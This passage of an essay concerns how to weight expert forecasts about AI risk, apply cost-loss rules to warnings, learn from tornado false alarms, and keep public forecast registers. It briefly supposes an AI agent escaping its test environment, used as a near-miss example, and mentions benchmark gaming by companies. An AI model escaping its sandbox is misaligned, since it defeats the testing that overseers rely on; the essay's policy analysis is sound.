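Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, another says 20 percent, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32 percent. Leaving out any other toss also shifts the forecast away from that toss's actual result.

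They are right about the bias, but the example also shows that weights from a short record can be unstable, because a single toss moved the first expert's weight from 50 to 80 percent. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 100 percent depending on which 13 questions the analysts used. Few people in the AI debate have even 16 settled forecasts.

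Complicated weighting can also be less accurate than no weighting. Graefe reanalysed forecasts of US presidential elections and found that a Bayesian weighting method had 31 percent more error than a simple average. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, found that performance weights could improve forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, but that nobody could guarantee this in advance.

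A listener can get most of the benefit without precise weights. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, describe a proof that if the sources' errors are independent and unbiased, any weights between equal and ideal are more accurate on average than equal weights. For example, if one source's average squared error is 1 and the other's is 4, the ideal weights are 80 and 20 percent, so giving the better source any weight between 50 and 80 percent improves on an even split.

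| Weight on the better source | Average squared error of the combination |
|---|---|
| 35% (leaning the wrong way) | 1.81 |
| 50% | 1.25 |
| 65% (halfway to ideal) | 0.91 |
| 80% (ideal) | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Moving halfway from equal weights to the best weights achieves three quarters of the possible gain, while moving equally far in the wrong direction loses more than the whole gain. Martini and Sprenger quote the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong's advice to use equal weights without strong evidence for unequal ones. The evidence on AI benchmarks seems strong enough to justify moving part of the way towards whoever has done better, but the evidence on extinction doesn't.

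The limits of Cooke's own method support the same conclusion. Hanea and Nane write that there is no reason to think good performance on one kind of task transfers to another. They recommend test questions on the same subject and in the same format as the real ones, but nobody can write such questions for human extinction. Colson and Cooke (2018) add that experts may have no predictive skill when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, as any AI catastrophe would.

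### Adding the other evidence

The main risk in combining a record with Goldman's other kinds of evidence is counting the same thing twice.

Interests matter because they affect how likely someone would be to make the same claim if it were false. If a chief executive would announce that powerful AI is close 90 percent of the time when it is and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, the announcement favours "close" by only 1.5 to 1. But if the executive made all their earlier forecasts while selling the same product, their record already reflects that interest, and discounting for it again would count it twice. A new interest calls for a new discount. Yann LeCun, for example, worked for Meta when he made his 2022 prediction about systems trained on text, and he now runs a company that would gain if language models failed.

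A long record on the subject already reflects what someone knows, so their credentials add little. In the Great Barrier Reef study, some of the 58 experts did better than their group's combined forecast, but Hemming and colleagues report that nobody could have picked them out by their credentials. Relevant knowledge deserves more weight when the record is short or covers a different subject.

Sometimes two people have good records on different parts of a problem. Martini and Sprenger imagine an economist and a political scientist forecasting China's growth over the next 50 years. The economist has been right about economic indicators, and the political scientist about political upheavals. Which record matters more depends on what will drive growth, and nobody knows that. They see this as a reason to give the two experts equal weight. A researcher who predicted benchmark scores and a forecaster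 who predicted how governments behave are in a similar position on AI risk.

When several people agree, it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose each person is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If one says yes, even odds become 1.5 to 1. If five say yes independently, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. But if four of them copied the first, the odds are still 1.5 to 1. For the same reason, a listener who has already used a market's price should give little extra weight to an AI forecaster that saw the price before answering. People who adopt a view because they trust someone's record should say so when they pass it on, or the next listener may count one source as two.

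Correcting for overlap can distract people from more useful work. In *combining forecasts*, a teacher estimating how a new autobiography would rank gave less weight to a reference class that overlapped with another, and the forecast moved from 34 to 36 percent. A colleague who looked at how autobiographies usually do, and at how well this one had been received so far, said well over 50 percent and was right.

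### Sources without a record

A listener who doesn't have an expert's record should start from how well similar experts usually do. Most of Cooke's experts gave ranges that were too narrow or otherwise badly calibrated, so when a new expert is "90 percent sure", the listener should probably be less than 90 percent sure, however impressive the expert is.

A short record should move the listener only slightly away from that starting point. If skill is steady and the rest is luck, the correlation of 0.36 from the later IARPA tournament means the best guess of a person's skill after 94 questions is 36 percent of the way from the group's average to the person's own score. After ten questions, it is only about 6 percent of the way. A newcomer and a commentator with ten settled predictions should therefore get nearly the same weight, unless one of those predictions was wildly wrong.

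Cooke's method also lets people build a record quickly. An AI researcher who has never published a forecast could give ranges for test results that an outside evaluator has collected but not yet released. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 such questions for a day's workshop. The answers would show whether about 90 percent of the results fall within the researcher's 90 percent ranges, but not whether the researcher is right about extinction.

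### Judging the argument instead of the person

Some people object that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. A valid proof stays valid even if its author was wrong about something else, and a listener who can check every step doesn't need the author's record. Relying on the record can even do harm. Anyone who dismissed Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism of Ajeya Cotra's model because of his failed forecasts from 1999 and 2001 would have missed an argument that has held up well.

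The objection is much weaker for listeners who can't check the steps, because they can judge the argument only by how convincing it sounds. Suppose a council member finds arguments convincing 80 percent of the time when the conclusion is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. A convincing argument then moves even odds to only 4 to 3. If a specialist is also convinced 80 percent of the time when the conclusion is true, but only 10 percent of the time when it is false, the same argument moves even odds to 8 to 1. The council member could easily learn more from the speaker's good record on the same subject.

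Most arguments have some steps a layperson can check and some they can't. Anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, but a listener needs either experience with the models or somebody to trust to judge its assumption that models can't fix their mistakes. The council member should accept the arithmetic whoever presents it, and use the track records of LeCun and his critics only to judge the assumption.

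## Acting on a warning and keeping public records

Someone who has judged how likely a warning is to be true still has to decide whether to act on it. That depends on how burdensome a precaution would be and how much harm it would prevent, so it can make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong.

### When a warning is worth heeding

Weather forecasters have used a simple rule for this decision since the early twentieth century. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss of *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, and going without it costs *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

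*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They price an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and the three sheep a wolf might kill at $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. If most of his warnings were near that level, as many as nine in ten would be false alarms and the villagers should still come, though in the story they stop after two or three false alarms.

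Precautions are often cheap compared with the losses they prevent. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists cost-to-loss ratios of 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains pain and anxiety similarly. They do the body little harm compared with missing a real danger, so we should expect a body that is working well to produce many false alarms.

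Someone might warn a city that hackers using AI will attack its payment system within a month. An attack would cost $50 million, and this person's warnings are wrong nine times in ten. The table shows what 100 such warnings would cost the city.

| The precaution | Ignoring all 100 warnings | Heeding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $1 million and always works | $500 million | $100 million |
| Costs $6 million and always works | $500 million | $600 million |
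| Costs $1 million and works one time in 20 | $500 million | $575 million |

The city wastes its money 90 times on the cheap, reliable precaution but still saves a net $400 million. The $6 million precaution costs 12 percent of the loss, which is too much to spend against a 10 percent chance of that loss. When a precaution prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C* ÷ (*eL*). The threshold is 40 percent for the precaution that works one time in 20.

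For warnings to be useful, attacks must also be more likely in months with a warning than in months without one. If attacks come in 10 percent of months either way, the city should take the cheap precaution every month and can ignore the warner. If they come in 10 percent of months with a warning but only 1 percent of months without one, the city can use the warnings to decide when to spend the money.

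A source's overall score can be a poor guide to whether its warnings are useful. Richardson examined European forecasts, made five days ahead, of heavy rain that falls on about 2 percent of days. Their Brier skill score was only 0.06, barely better than quoting the base rate. But someone whose precaution cost about 2 percent of the loss could get roughly 60 percent of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. The skill score is so low because it is in effect an average over users with every ratio of precaution cost to loss from 0 to 1, and for most of them precautions are expensive relative to the loss. A council choosing a cheap precaution could therefore benefit from heeding a source with a low score.

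The rule also shows when a disagreement between sources matters. AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Both estimates support a precaution that is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 percent, and neither supports one that needs 10 percent. A listener has to choose between the groups only when a precaution's threshold falls between their estimates. Weighting the groups by their benchmark results moved the combined estimate by little more than one percentage point at most, so those results would change few decisions.

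Richardson points out that the simple rule assumes people can put a number on every consequence and care only about their average costs over many decisions. This makes it hard to apply to extinction, which has no agreed monetary value and which nobody can average over many decisions. If someone values the loss at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies spending $1 billion, and a large enough loss would justify spending any amount.

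Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem with arguments for precaution, and add that the harms of excessive caution are easy to miss. Rules that only big companies can afford to follow may drive out small ones, and nobody can count research that never happened. These harms belong in *C*. If restrictions on AI development raise the risk of disaster, as Narayanan and Kapoor think likely, then *e* is negative and no probability of disaster is high enough to justify them.

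The rule gives a fairly clear answer on whether to keep offline backups for a payment system, or to employ a few government staff who know how to test AI models. Its answer on halting the training of new models is much less clear, because it depends on guesses about *p*, *L* and *e* that differ enormously between reasonable people.

### Whether false alarms stop people listening

If people make the villagers' mistake and stop responding after false alarms, a warner who follows the rule exactly could end up protecting nobody.

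Roulston and Smith work through a simple case. They assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common, and that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters start issuing warnings. If forecasters warn at 10 percent, 10 percent of people respond. Suppose also that the precaution costs next to nothing. The share of all losses that warnings prevent at a threshold *t* is then

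*t*(1 − *t*²).

Issuing a warning whenever the probability reaches 10 percent prevents about 10 percent of the losses. The best threshold is 58 percent, which prevents 38 percent of them, even though the usual rule would call for a warning at almost any probability. At the time, Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather.

Roulston and Smith found that when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for a warning cuts costs by less than 5 percent, because so few confident warnings are left to give. This weakens the case for AI warners to keep quiet until they are fairly sure. Extinction warnings are an extreme case, since hardly anyone would ever reach 58 percent. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to publish the probability itself and let each person decide what to do about it.

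Tornadoes provide the best evidence on how people respond to warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal.

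Deaths are a real outcome, but they don't show directly that people ignored the warnings. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to study trust in tornado warnings and how people said they would respond. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. The warnings in the survey were hypothetical, though, and people may behave differently when they hear a siren.

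In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a warning what they had actually done. The actual share of false alarms in a county helped predict whether people took protective action, but it didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. That is odd if false alarms affect action by making people lose faith in warnings. People also meant very different things by "false alarm", and some didn't know what it meant.

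*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports contrary results from a survey of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states, whose answers were matched to county records. On average, 87 or 88 percent of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false alarms, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where all of them had been. A county's false alarm rate didn't predict whether respondents took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice when nothing happens.

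The studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response somewhat, but much less than in the fable. Forecasters can't easily avoid this problem by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful, so they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice increased deaths by about the same amount, so trading one for the other would not have saved lives.

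Tornado warnings are a shaky comparison for AI warnings. A tornado warning comes from one agency, and people know within the hour what happened. AI warnings come from hundreds of people with different views, and a listener may distrust all of them because one person predicted a date that proved wrong. None of the tornado studies tests for this. Extinction warnings also rarely include a date after which they would count as false alarms, so a listener who counts every uneventful year against them will lose trust far too quickly.

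Near misses are hard to classify for both tornado warnings and AI warnings. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official measure of false alarms misrepresents how many there were. For example, a warning counts as a false alarm if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area, even though the people inside it had good reason to shelter. If an AI agent escapes its test environment but does little damage, it is similarly unclear whether to count an earlier warning as a false alarm, so a register of AI warnings would need a category for such cases.

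Volcanologists face a similar choice, with much more at stake in each warning. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, and at Ontake in Japan in 2014, drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a week without an eruption doesn't make the alert look like a mistake. Someone warning about AI risk could similarly publish a probability and update it every few months.

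### Confident speakers and accurate ones

Public records are useful only if people pay attention to them. Some experiments suggest that people do, at least when shown the record.

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues gave college students the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one hesitant. At first the students found the confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had made the same mistake about something else they had done that day, though only the confident one had been sure about it. According to the British Psychological Society, the students then believed the hesitant witness more.

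In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom people believed depended on whether the witnesses had been confident about the right things. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the public to use calibration, and people seem to learn to judge others this way. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down badly calibrated informants, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

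The conditions were very favourable, however, because the students learned about the error immediately and without effort, and nobody disputed it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when people could see they were inaccurate, but that people went back to trusting confidence when this feedback was missing or costly. Most people listening to a debate about AI are in that second situation. They hear a confident forecast on television, and by the time it comes due they have forgotten it or don't have time to check it.

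How a speaker shows confidence also matters. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018) compared people who put their confidence into words with people who showed it through their manner. Nathan Meikle told the Harvard Business Review (2018) that candidates who showed overconfidence only through their manner remained the most trusted choice, even after people learned that it was unjustified. Confidence put into words is easier to hold against a speaker, though predictions usually leave some room for excuses. Meikle's example in Medical Xpress (2018) is a commentator named Adelman, who left himself almost none by predicting that a war would be a "cakewalk".

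A chief executive who says that AI will "probably be fine", or a scientist who says we are "running out of time", may keep the public's trust whatever happens. Giving a written probability makes that harder. These studies concerned witnesses, advisers and job candidates, and I am guessing that they apply to scientists arguing about extinction. People also have political loyalties in the AI debate that they don't have when judging a stranger's account of a car crash.

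### Preparing for several futures

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, rather than find the forecaster with the best record and plan for whatever that forecaster thinks most likely. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Preparing for more than one outcome can make sense even when forecasters are good. Suppose the best forecaster in the world is perfectly calibrated and gives slow progress an 80 percent chance and fast progress 20 percent. A government that prepares only for slow progress has a one in five chance of being unprepared. If preparing for fast progress costs less than a fifth of the damage it would prevent, then under the cost-loss rule the government should prepare for that too.

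Some measures are useful in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress, looked for such "no-regrets" actions. Other measures make sense only if advanced AI is coming soon, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly when a policy rests on that assumption.

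They also time each policy according to the evidence it needs. Before a model is released, safety measures should respond to what it can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but the systems that deliver it take years to build and have to be ready by then.

Officials would choose in advance some observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. Examples are AI completing several-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would revise plans that assume a slow timetable.

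These triggers need to be defined as carefully as forecasts. Someone could argue that Claude already writes enough of Anthropic's code to meet the research trigger, and someone else could reply that writing code is only part of research. If officials haven't chosen a measure beforehand, they will have that argument when they need to decide whether to act.

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically, because they think it is too hard to specify in advance what a threshold will mean or what the right response will be. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They are probably right that the response is too hard to specify in advance, but officials can easily explain away a trigger that commits them to nothing. A reasonable compromise would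 be to require officials to hold a review within, say, 60 days and publish the reasons for whatever they decide.

The scenario approach also has weaknesses. There are far more plausible futures than any budget can cover, and deciding which ones are "plausible" and how much to spend on each requires judging how probable they are, even if nobody writes a number down. Track records help with these judgments, especially for events in the next year or two, such as when a trigger is likely to be met. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

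Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready by then. If a forecaster with one of the best scores agreed with those company heads, that would be a good reason to start with whatever can be done quickly.

Sarma and colleagues also cite two episodes that show why forecasters should be independent of the companies they assess. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one Meta released.

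The RAND report also shows how hard complete independence is to achieve. The report discloses that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work and checked the facts. I don't see signs that this biased the recommendations, some of which would be inconvenient for those companies, but a reader who takes the advice on independence seriously would want to know about it.

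### Records that people could look up

The public can use track records only if somebody collects them before anyone knows who will be right. There are several ways to collect them, and each suits different speakers.

Standing panels of experts already exist, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the most developed. Panel members all answer the same dated questions, so their scores are comparable and nobody can pick only the questions they like. But a council member wants to know about the people testifying, most of whom aren't on any panel. It would help if well-known warners and sceptics joined one and agreed to publish their individual scores. Those who declined would have to explain why.

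AI companies know things that panels don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. A regulator could ask each company to file dated forecasts every six months about its next models' abilities, its own use of AI in research and the incidents it expects. The forecasts could stay sealed until they came due, to protect trade secrets. Sarma and colleagues suggest something similar for data on how far AI is automating AI research, using standard formats so that companies could later share the data securely. They warn that no company will want to go first, because of competition and the fear of regulation, so sharing would require an industry agreement or a government request.

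The sealed forecasts would be revealing even if they were inaccurate. If a company tells the public that a danger is remote while privately giving it a 30 percent chance, people will eventually be able to see that. But the company has some control over the outcome, since it can delay a release by a month to make its forecast come true.

Outside reviewers can check claims that aren't forecasts, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Reviewers depend on the company for access, and a company that dislikes a review can refuse the next one. Legally requiring companies to give access would remove that threat. Reviewers should also build track records of their own, since their assessments often contain predictions about what the next models will be able to do.

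Official advisers are the easiest people to keep records for, because a government can make recording forecasts part of their job. Whenever they advised that something was likely or unlikely, they would enter a probability, a date and a test in a register. Conditional entries would be especially useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials ignore forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. An adviser could register two probabilities, one if the government adopts the policy and one if it doesn't, but only the one whose condition was met could be scored.

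A register like this needs to run for some years before its scores mean much. Until then, it would still be useful, mainly because it would make advisers say clearly what they mean.

### How people would game the records

The simplest way to inflate a score is to answer easy questions. An adviser who averages a poor Brier score of 0.20 on 20 hard questions can add 80 near-certain ones, scoring 0.001 on each, and improve the average to 0.04. Giving everyone the same questions prevents this. Where that isn't possible, the register should show how each person's score compares with the crowd's on the same questions.

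Contests tempt forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose 1,000 people answer ten independent questions, and everyone correctly believes that each event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of the prize. If one of them instead claims to be certain that all ten events will happen, that person's expected Brier score gets worse. But they will beat everyone else if at least nine of the events happen, which raises their chance of winning to 15 percent, about 150 times what it was.

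Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honesty only when people care about their average score, and a prize for first place makes them care about finishing first. Organisers can instead pay everyone according to their score, or rank people only over hundreds of questions. The same temptation exists outside tournaments. A commentator who makes one wild prediction that comes true can keep a reputation from it for years, because hardly anyone will remember their other predictions.

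Other forecasters will make safe predictions. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed mathematically that experts who want to look accurate typically don't report honestly what they observed, even when everyone will later see the outcome. In one simplified case, everyone thinks an event is 80 percent likely, but an expert has private evidence that it won't happen. Evidence of this kind is right 60 percent of the time, so by Bayes' rule the expert should now say 73 percent. If the public only asks for a yes or no, the expert will say yes like everyone else, and the public never learns about the evidence.

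Asking for probabilities fixes that case, but it doesn't stop people from copying each other's numbers, which makes a crowd look more certain than it should. Organisers can collect each person's first forecast before showing them anyone else's, then let them revise it and keep both versions. The first forecasts would show how much people disagreed before they saw anyone else's.

Companies can also game what the questions measure. A company that has forecast a high score on some benchmark can train its model on similar problems until the model reaches that score, without making it much better at anything else. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with hidden questions that independent evaluators keep replacing, which would also make company forecasts harder to rig.

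Silence is the hardest of these to deal with. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, ran an experiment in which leaders knew more than their followers about whether a joint investment would pay off. The leaders sometimes protected their credibility by not recommending investments that could have been profitable. An AI adviser who fears a reputation for false alarms could withhold a warning for the same reason.

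A government can require its own advisers to answer a fixed list of questions, and record the base rate as the answer to any they leave blank. It can't require this of independent scientists, whose best protection is a public that scores probabilities properly. Suppose a scientist registers a 10 percent chance for each of ten different AI accidents, and one of them happens. A journalist looking for false alarms would count nine, but the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. Anyone who could take a cheap precaution against each accident would have been right to do so all ten times.
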